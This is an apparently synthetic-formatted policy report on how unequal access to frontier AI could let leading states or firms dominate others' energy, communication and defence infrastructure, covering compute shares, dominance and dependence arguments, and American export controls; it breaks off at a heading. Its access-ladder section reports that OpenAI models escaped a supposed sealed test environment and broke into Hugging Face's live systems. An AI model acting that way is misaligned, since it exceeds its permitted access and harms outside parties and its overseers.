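# Unequal access to advanced AI and control of energy, communication and defence

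## Who has advanced AI, and what it means to control infrastructure

A handful of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Those companies, and the governments they answer to, decide who else may use the systems and on what terms. Researchers in security studies, economics and AI policy disagree about how much this matters. Some think a country far ahead in AI could come to control the energy supply, communications and defences of other countries. Others expect rivals to catch up before that happens, or think power stations and armies change too slowly for a lead in software to give a country that much control. The dispute is hard to follow because people often leave unclear what they mean by "having" advanced AI and "controlling" infrastructure.

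### The ladder of access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. To make one, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the numbers until the program's output is good. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file. Anyone with this file and enough compute can run the model. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

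Access to AI therefore depends on how close someone is to that file. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) makes the broadest distinction, between producer states, which host frontier developers (in practice the United States and China), and dependent states, which must get frontier AI from a producer. There are roughly five positions within and across these groups.

A developer that uses a model only internally has the most access to it. Its staff have the model before anyone else, can run it on as many chips as the company can spare, and can switch off the filters that make the public version refuse some requests. This freedom carries risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken into the live systems of another firm, Hugging Face, while running with reduced safeguards in what the company thought was a sealed test environment.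 Very few parties can take this access away, including the developer's government and, if the developer rents its chips, the owner of the data centre.

The next level down is release to chosen partners, such as a government agency or a security company. Partners often get a model early, and sometimes get a version that ordinary customers never do. When the British and American government testing institutes compared the hacking skills of several models in July 2026, they ran the American ones with system-level safeguards disabled to measure the most the models could do. A partner's access depends on the developer's goodwill and on the developer's government, which may insist on approving the list of partners.

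Most users reach frontier AI on the third rung, through a paid interface open to the public. A business can build products on this, and a programmer can give the model long tasks to carry out alone. The model runs on machines that the developer owns or rents, and customers never hold the weights. The developer can monitor their use, change the model, raise the price or close their accounts. Some of that oversight is useful. In September 2025 the American developer Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. But the same oversight may worry a foreign ministry that relies on the agent. The developer's government can also restrict access. In June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for everyone.

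The fourth rung is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run. The holder can keep it on a private network, retrain it on local data and remove its refusals, and nobody can recall the copy. But running a large model takes many advanced chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, the entire memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and running the model takes more memory still. So a chip supplier, or its government, can still put pressure on a country that runs open-weight models by withholding chips, and the developer can decline to publish its next model. Open-weight models also tend to be weaker than the best closed ones, as Kimi K3 was on those July tests.

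The lowest level of access is none at all. Sometimes a law or a developer's terms shut a country out. More often the obstacle is practical. Even a free model is no use to someone whose phone has no signal. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, poor connectivity, and shortages of data and skills among the things that hold back the use of AI across developing regions.

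The rungs rank access by how early and how freely the best models can be used, with no access at the bottom. They do not measure how secure that access is. A foreign official can switch off a favoured partner's access to the best model, but cannot switch off a second-rate model that a ministry runs on its own machines. One country can also occupy several rungs at once, with its banks on a paid interface, its army on downloaded weights and its remote villages offline.

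### How unequal access is now

Compute is the easiest part of AI access to measure, because chips pass through customs and data centres are visible in satellite photographs. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government AI projects launched in April 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China. That widely cited figure rests on data from mid-2025 and combines two very unequal shares. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) places almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025, which leaves China with about 15 per cent.

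A newer count, which uses a different method, gives China a smaller share. The research group Epoch AI used customs records and data on domestic production to track where AI chips went. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, as of October 2026, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes for itself. All other countries together have between a tenth and a fifth, depending on which of the two counts is used.

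The figures for China are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026), using an earlier Epoch AI dataset of large clusters, treats them as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" were smuggled into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, a unit that lets analysts add up chips of different makes.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around two million.

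Single sites show the same gap. In November 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the Chinese site holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in March 2026, and draws 170 megawatts for its computers. Colossus 2 must therefore hold more than a million H100-equivalents. Horinger is projected to have 141,000 in early 2028, still a small fraction of what Colossus 2 already has. China could spread its chips over many sites, so comparing two sites cannot establish how the countries compare, but the result is consistent with the national totals.

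The gap is much larger for countries further down. South Korea is making one of the more serious efforts among the dependent states. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained a large model from scratch there with government backing, using at most 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days. Colossus 2 has the computing power of several hundred such clusters. Like most such projects, the Korean one relied on American chips. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

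Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they depend on. For instance, Epoch AI's data lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, an older site owned by its competitor SpaceXAI.

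AI use is spread much more widely than compute, and in a different pattern. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, which produces text, images or code on request, in a given period. In the second quarter of 2026 the world figure was 18.8 per cent, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's report. The average was 28.8 per cent in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2 per cent in the Global South. The northern figure was 27.5 per cent one quarter earlier, according to Microsoft's own report (2026), and the gap between the two groups is still widening. Individual countries differ even more, from 73.3 per cent in the United Arab Emirates to 13.4 per cent in Thailand, for example, according to a summary of the same report on the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

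The United States, with most of the world's compute, ranked 21st, with an estimated 33.0 per cent of working-age adults using generative AI. A country can evidently use a lot of AI while producing almost none at the frontier, and the countries that use it most may be the most exposed if a producer withdraws it. Microsoft estimates these shares from anonymised activity on its own platforms, scaled up to national populations, and Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure also counts a student who asked a chatbot one question the same as an engineer who directs AI agents all day, so it doesn't show how extensively people use AI.

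### Four kinds of control over infrastructure

A facility's owner and its daily user may be different, as with Anthropic's tenancy at Colossus 1. The same is true of power grids, telephone networks and weapons. "Control" of such systems covers at least four relationships, and a power grid illustrates all of them.

Owning a system means holding legal title to it and a claim on its profits. If a foreign fund buys 40 per cent of the company that owns a country's high-voltage lines, for example, it collects dividends and votes on where to build new lines. But it does so under the host country's law, and the host can seize its shares in a crisis.

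Operating a system means making the decisions that keep it running. Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match from second to second, so when demand climbs in the evening, a dispatcher orders a gas plant to raise its output. A contractor who runs the dispatch software shares control of the grid even if they own none of its equipment.

Disrupting a system means stopping or degrading it against the will of its owner and operator. For example, an intruder might use an engineer's stolen password to open the circuit breakers at several substations, cutting power to a city until crews drive out and close them by hand. Cutting the power this way does not show that the intruder could keep it running.

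Denying a system means withholding it from chosen others while keeping it for oneself. For example, a country that sells electricity to its neighbour might cut off the supply during a dispute. This may cause the same blackout as a hack, but the seller does it without breaking into any system and can offer to restore the supply in return for a concession. Denial requires a chokepoint, which is a point in a network or supply chain whose holder can cut others off, and it works only while the victim has no substitute.

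A lead in AI would help with each of these forms of control in a different way. It could bring in the money to buy a grid, make a company so good at dispatch that foreign utilities hire it, or supply the skill to break in. Where AI has become a necessary input, the leader could also withhold access to it. Evidence about one of these routes is weak evidence about the others. A test in which a model breaks into a simulated utility is evidence about disruption, but it tells us very little about whether the model's owner could run a hostile country's grid for a year, which would take the cooperation of thousands of local workers or an army to replace it. The effects also differ in how long they last. Repair crews can undo many acts of sabotage within hours or weeks, whereas a contract to operate a network can run for decades.

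This report considers energy, communication and defence together because each depends on the other two. Grid operators read sensors and send commands over communication lines. Telephone exchanges and mobile masts draw power from the grid, and their backup batteries typically last for hours, so a long blackout cuts off communication between the engineers who need to coordinate the restart. Armed forces buy civilian electricity and lease capacity on commercial cables and satellites, and they also guard the cables and power stations. Someone who can disrupt one of these systems may also disrupt part of another without further effort.

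AI itself depends on energy and communication infrastructure. Data centres need electricity in amounts that grids struggle to deliver, and the Carnegie Endowment lists grid capacity first among the domestic constraints that make the American lead in compute fragile. This gives China, which is behind in chips, some advantages of its own. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), compares China with the "G7+", the Group of Seven industrial democracies and their partners, layer by layer. It rates the G7+ as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, with a slight edge in connectivity infrastructure, and the two sides as level in AI models. It finds that China leads in energy and dominates critical raw materials and connected devices, so no single country is ahead in everything that control of infrastructure would require.

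### Four views of the danger

Some writers argue that a lead in AI can reinforce itself by speeding up research and economic growth, until the leader's dominance is permanent. Others worry about dependence, because a state that produces AI need not conquer other countries if it can cut them off from models, chips or networks they cannot do without. Sceptics of both views reply that advantages spread to rivals, and that physical, economic and political limits hold back the leader. Other writers worry less about relations between countries than about the leading country itself, where a few executives or officials who control the best models might escape the checks on their power.

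Much of this disagreement is over questions of fact. How long does a lead last before others copy it or find a substitute? How much does a better model help someone run or wreck a power grid or communications network whose defenders have good models too? Could any advantage in AI remove a nuclear-armed state's ability to retaliate? If a rival feared this, would sabotage or war stop the leader, and would the rival have any reason to believe the leader's promise of restraint? Inside the leading country, who could refuse an order once machines have replaced the people who used to carry it out?

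## The view that a lead in AI can become lasting dominance

Some writers think that a country far enough ahead in AI could overrule all the others, perhaps permanently. They usually describe this with terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One is "decisive strategic advantage", which his book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as a lead in technology and other assets large enough to permit complete world domination. A state could have such an advantage for years without using it.

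A state could be wrong about whether its lead is large enough to dominate others. For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, one participant suggested that the Americans could have used the bombs to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to the Germans, and that losing a few cities would probably have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. The United States could have found out for certain only by starting the war.

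The other term, singleton, describes what could follow if someone used such an advantage successfully. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces.

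Bostrom thinks that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and he sees benefits in a good one, such as preventing arms races. If people created it early enough, it could also stop any one state from seizing a decisive lead. His main worry is that nobody could correct a bad one. When a state governs badly today, some of its people leave, competitors overtake it, and reformers can point to better-run countries. Under a bad singleton there would be no other countries. He writes that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its technology to stop others from catching up, and that good enough surveillance might then keep it in power for ever.

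### The argument step by step

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the belief that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else the "dominance doctrine", and document it from its holders' own statements. The argument has five steps:

1. AI takes over much of the work of AI research, which speeds up progress.
2. At this faster pace, a small lead grows into a large one.
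3. The leader turns its better AI into new weapons, hacking power or wealth.
4. It uses these before any rival catches up.
5. It then prevents rivals from ever catching up.

AI already does part of the work of AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at the major AI companies, though four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on its progress toward recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes that report as arguably more important than the company's public dispute with the American government that month.

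*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the full version of this process "intelligence recursion". If it made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year. But writing code is only part of research. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it instantaneous, the research would go only twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI that can also choose experiments and interpret the results, and enough chips to run the experiments.

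A lead of the same length matters more when research moves faster. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If research becomes ten times faster for both, six months brings as much progress as five years did before. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap between the two developers' systems is much wider. This is why Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the series Situational Awareness (2024) and probably the most forceful statement of the whole view, he says that a few months could separate AI roughly as capable as a human from superintelligence, or AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

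Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives a reason why the lead might also grow when measured in time. A developer with more chips can run more experiments to find better algorithms, then use the resulting models to help build their successors. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It believes the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by enforcing chip export controls more strictly and stopping Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has a commercial interest in these policies.

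Anthropic went further in a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, predicting that the companies that trained the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". No country, at least, has gained such a lead. In May 2026 Anthropic claimed only that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

Whether a lead in AI can become lasting dominance probably depends mainly on how fast AI improves. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part in Katja Grace's discussion, accepted that very rapid improvement could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. If improvement were slower, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still account for only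 about an eighth of world output at 2014 levels.

Kokotajlo (2019) used historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* to argue that a more gradual change would be enough to give the leader such an advantage. By "soft takeoff" he means something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. A few months later he decided that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed", and he set out an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

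Aschenbrenner argues that better AI could bring military power, and his main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 dead and 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. Aschenbrenner credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in areas such as guided munitions, sensors and stealth. He reasons that if superintelligence packed a century of military invention into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could bring an equally lopsided victory.

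The example shows how badly an army with older equipment can lose, but it is weaker evidence that a technological lead can bring world domination. The coalition expelled Iraq from Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power, where he stayed for another twelve years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, although Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome those too.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", in which one state has superweapons that nobody else can counter, from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can prevail in conflicts below the nuclear level while its rivals keep their nuclear deterrents. Anthropic gives an example that requires no new weapon. In April 2026, it gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them into an attack. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such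 a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

People who hold this view disagree most about what the leader would or should do with its advantage. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead an alliance of democracies and use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. His model is the bargain over nuclear technology, in which countries that gave up nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Washington would offer China and other adversaries a share of the benefits and a guarantee not to interfere in their affairs, in return for limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Hendrycks and colleagues take the possibility of a monopoly just as seriously, but they expect rivals to sabotage the leading project before it gains one.

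AI companies have mostly not claimed that a lead would bring permanent dominance. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that if China could get millions of advanced chips, it and the United States would both have extremely powerful AI, and China's industrial base might give it the overall lead. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and their temporary lead might become "a durable advantage", because AI can help make smarter AI. Amodei called this only a possibility and said it was unclear whether a world with one leader would last. Anthropic now says that a large lead reinforces itself by attracting allies and talent that extend it, but that the race has no finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

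The claim that the leader could shut everyone else out for good comes mainly from Bostrom, who treats it as one possibility among several, and from Aschenbrenner, who fears it most from a dictator with a robot police force. Amadori and colleagues describe how the leader might do this, by using threats or force to stop every other AI programme. They also point out that the argument assumes the leader can control its own superintelligence. People who expect roughly the same pace of progress but doubt that anyone could control such a system conclude that the leader would lose along with everyone else.

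### How one country might outgrow the rest

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), the researcher Tom Davidson asks whether the leading AI country could become so rich that it gained a decisive strategic advantage without acting aggressively or breaking any international norms. He calls the essay speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

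In recent history countries have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. If they grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and would still be eight times the size in a century.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this by letting a country buy workers. Davidson uses the term for AI that can do mental work and, through robots, physical work. Today a factory owner can spend profits on more machines, but the number of people available to run them grows slowly however much the owner spends. If AI and robots can do the work, profits can buy labour too. An economy twice the size could then add twice as many machines and robot workers each year, which is enough to keep growth exponential. It could also pay for twice as much research, and better technology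 would make every machine and robot more productive. The percentage growth rate would therefore rise as the economy got bigger, which Davidson calls superexponential growth.

He illustrates it with the equation

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size speeds up growth. In an economy that follows this equation, the growth rate at any moment is k times its current output. Take k = 0.01, measure time in years, and give one country a starting output of 2 and another a starting output of 1. The larger begins by growing at 2 per cent a year and the smaller at 1 per cent. Their outputs then develop like this:

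| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

In year 49 the larger country is growing at a rate of 100 per cent a year and the smaller one at just under 2 per cent. Both have followed the same equation, and the larger one's only advantage was its head start. The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, so it could describe a real economy only until something like energy or raw materials ran short.

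Davidson reckons that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of the world's output in this way. He finds this plausible because he thinks the most advanced technology could let an economy double within weeks. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. If they are right, the ratio between two countries' outputs would stay close to where it started. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, study a related idea they call decisive economic advantage, in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower can no longer contest it.

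### Trade, copying and other objections

The example assumes that each country relies only on its own output, but countries that trade heavily grow more like a single economy. Suppose the country with an output of 1 forms a trading bloc with two others of the same size. Under the same equation, the bloc grows from 3 to 30 in 30 years, while the largest country grows from 2 to only 5.

With trade, therefore, a country or bloc can outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could take it past half, because Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (A quarter share can't rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold while output elsewhere stayed the same, the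 share would be 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

But no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, such as the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the chips' circuits. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more chips. Davidson replies that if a sudden break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country that had produced more than half of world output would still produce more than half. That country could also separate gradually, or threaten a break to negotiate better terms.

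His reply depends on both sides losing equally. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output and everyone else has 40. If the break cuts the leader's output by two thirds and everyone else's by one third, the leader ends up with 20 per cent of the original total and the others with about 27. So who controls the parts of the supply chain that are hardest to replace may matter as much as who starts out bigger.

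Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that countries behind the frontier can copy the leader. They can skip much of the research by adopting what others have discovered, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The same thing happens in AI. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better the more computing it used to answer a question. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon built on American training techniques to make its own, R1. Companies can also train their own models on the answers they get from a rival's AI, and engineers can take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy.

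Commerce would spread the technology even without deliberate copying. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by deploying their systems abroad. In Davidson's example, German workers follow instructions from American AI to make advanced robots in German factories. Those robots and the next generation they help build are both in Germany. A single American AI company might keep most of the profit, but if several competed, the German firms might keep most of it. The US government could ban such sales, but that would reduce American companies' revenue and might shift the business to Chinese competitors.

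Copying might still be too slow. Suppose AI in the leading country invents new products a hundred times faster than people do today, while human engineers elsewhere need a year to work out how each one is made. By the time they finish, the product will be long out of date. If the engineers abroad have AI nearly as good as the leader's, copying speeds up too and the objection becomes strong again. Whether the lead lasts therefore depends heavily on whether the leader sells its best AI systems abroad.

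Davidson concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. For the United States, this would mean blocking profitable exports and shutting out friendly democracies, which many Americans would oppose. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to try together to outgrow authoritarian countries, by extending today's chip export controls to AGI. A small group that had seized power might also try to outgrow the world.

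Members of such a bloc would have reason to worry that some of them could later be left behind in the same way. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson offers several answers and finds two especially compelling. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop part of its economy from breaking away.

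Even a country with 99 per cent of world output would not automatically dominate the rest. The American economy is far larger than North Korea's, but North Korea's nuclear weapons still deter an attack. The richer country could dominate completely only if it could also use its wealth to find a way to counter such weapons.

### Seizing unclaimed resources

A lead based on better technology might also run out. Once the leader reaches the limits of what technology can do, its growth will slow, and other countries can catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could stay ahead by using its temporary advantage to take resources that nobody yet owns.

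The most important of these are in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect most of the rest would have an enormous advantage over countries that stayed on the ground. Suppose a country has 90 per cent of world output when this becomes possible, and takes 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. Its share has not grown, but it no longer needs better technology to keep it, because countries that copied its technology would still be short of sunlight.

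It is less clear that space could make a country dominant in the first place. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the new resources. It would need some first-mover advantage to take more than 90 per cent, and other countries would have good reason to resist if they expected this. Davidson suggests that the leader might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty, and he leaves open whether such a winner-takes-all contest would occur. The leader would also face a legal obstacle, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space.

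Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would have fewer internal disagreements than a country, and might find it easier to turn down sales that helped its rivals. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. Then, before losing that monopoly, it would have to build more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the about $400 trillion held by everyone else combined. If it began with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion.

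He originally expected physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that the relevant moment comes after AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, when doubling might be much faster, and he now finds the scenario more plausible. The company would still need its government not to intervene while it built an industrial base that it could turn to making weapons.

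## The view that power comes from being able to cut others off

If hospitals, banks and armies around the world come to rely on American or Chinese AI, the governments of those two countries gain power over everyone else because they could cut off the supply. This argument is more modest than the one for lasting dominance, since it doesn't require AI to improve very fast or rivals to fail at copying it. The producer's lead can be small, and can stay small, as long as customers have no good substitute ready.

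### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the general theory in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They point out that international networks rarely grow evenly. Newcomers connect where most others have already connected, so money, data and components end up passing through a few hubs. Many people had instead expected trade to make countries depend on each other about equally, which would discourage all of them from causing trouble. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut an opponent off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate.

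One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose network carries the messages that banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records and searched them for terrorist financing. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, and Iran struggled to collect payment for its oil.

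A government can use a hub to cut others off only if it also has laws and agencies that let it give orders to the company that runs it. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States used the internet much more for watching people than for cutting them off, partly because it lacked institutions suited to cutting them off.

Frontier AI is well suited to both effects because a few developers, most of them subject to American law, serve the whole world and can monitor their customers. Anthropic, for example, keeps customer data from its model Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse.

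A bank joins SWIFT because other banks use it, and a bank that left on its own would have nobody to send messages to. An AI model, by contrast, works just as well if nobody else uses it, and a programmer can often switch to a competitor's model by changing a few lines of code. The power to withhold AI therefore depends on the frontier premium, which is how much more useful the best systems are than open or cheap alternatives. If the premium is small, losing access does a country little harm.

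### Leicht's permanent periphery

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht argues that the premium will be large and that countries without frontier AI should worry more than Americans do. He assumes that AI will keep improving and that American developers will take most of the profits. Americans would then have some protection, because their government can tax the developers, restrict them or shut them down. Citizens of the other 193 countries he counts have no such power over the developers.

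Those countries would still bear the risks. A criminal with a good model can attack a hospital in a country that has never bought such a model, and a foreign factory that uses AI well can undercut a local one that doesn't. These countries are less certain to get the benefits. Leicht expects American developers and officials to favour American customers because of fear of misuse, a shortage of computing capacity, and fear of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

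He draws on events in the spring of 2026. When Anthropic first shared Mythos, a model capable of hacking, in April, it gave no firm or government outside the United States access. Washington objected when the company wanted to add more users. By late May, a handful of American firms had been using the model for two months while nearly everyone else waited.

Being two months behind the best models may matter a great deal in a contest, though it matters little to someone who wants a letter translated. If a bank's attackers have this month's model, last month's may not be good enough to defend the bank, even if it would have looked impressive a year ago. Leicht argues that the same is true of hacking, financial trading and some commercial services, so no fixed level of quality is ever enough for them. He concedes that it is not yet clear how much of an advantage the frontier will keep. He also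 thinks Chinese companies are giving up on publishing their models' weights, though Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an exception.

Countries that miss out on growth from AI also lose bargaining power. If AI makes the leading economies grow much faster, exports such as Japanese machines and Italian suits will buy a shrinking share of what the world produces. Such countries will have less to offer in return for access to the next model, and without access they will fall further behind. Leicht thinks a country that has spent its money on a second-best AI industry is especially badly placed, because the leader already has something better.

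He is just as worried about attempts to escape dependence on foreign AI. Suppose a government makes its manufacturers buy domestic AI that is worse than what their foreign competitors use. Their products become less competitive, so the government has to protect them with tariffs, and then protect the firms that buy from them. South Korea and Taiwan built industries behind trade barriers and then rejoined the world market, but they were growing faster than the countries they were catching up with. An ageing European economy behind such barriers would be growing more slowly than the rest of the world, and the gap would be widening.

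Leicht himself would prefer countries to bargain for access now, while they still have something to trade. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra argues that a later version of his proposal would increase dependence. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she objects above all to the suggestion that Europe should pay almost any price for American models. Leicht's fear of having no access and Caffarra's fear of the terms attached to it both assume that the supplier has more power than the buyer.

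### Withholding chips

A producer state can withhold AI chips, model weights, or the use of a running model. The United States has tried to withhold all three through export controls, which are laws that require a government licence to supply goods, software or knowledge to foreigners.

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also applied outside the United States. A factory in Taiwan that used American tools to make such a chip for a Chinese customer needed a licence, as did American engineers who helped Chinese factories make advanced chips.

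The first version of the rules covered chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, which were slower only in their connections, and sold them to China. BIS extended the rules to cover these chips in October 2023. But in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

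Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy, for instance by using a data centre in Malaysia over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips, or less than 1 per cent of the computing power at Huawei's site in Horinger. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

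The same rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also lists penalties it may impose on countries that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on their exports to the United States. Controls first meant to hold back China now affect how these five countries build their data centres.

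Cutting off a customer's supply of chips works slowly, because the customer keeps the chips it already has. It feels the loss over the following years, as those chips wear out and its competitors buy better ones.

### Withholding weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for rationing AI across the whole world. It put countries into three tiers:

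- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced chips almost freely.
- Most other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, would each have a limit of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centre companies.
- China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo could buy practically none.

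The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, with exceptions for trusted companies and destinations. It exempted open-weight models.

The tiers divided the European Union, with Spain in the top tier and Portugal in the second. Chip companies and governments protested. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. BIS never enforced it, but did not formally remove it until the November 2026 rule, which also deletes the special category for model weights.

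Even if the control on weights had been in force, it would have changed little for most foreign users of American AI, because they never receive the weights. It would mainly have affected where American developers could put the data centres that serve those users. Stopping those users from using a model at all would require an order restricting access to the running model.

### The order of June 2026

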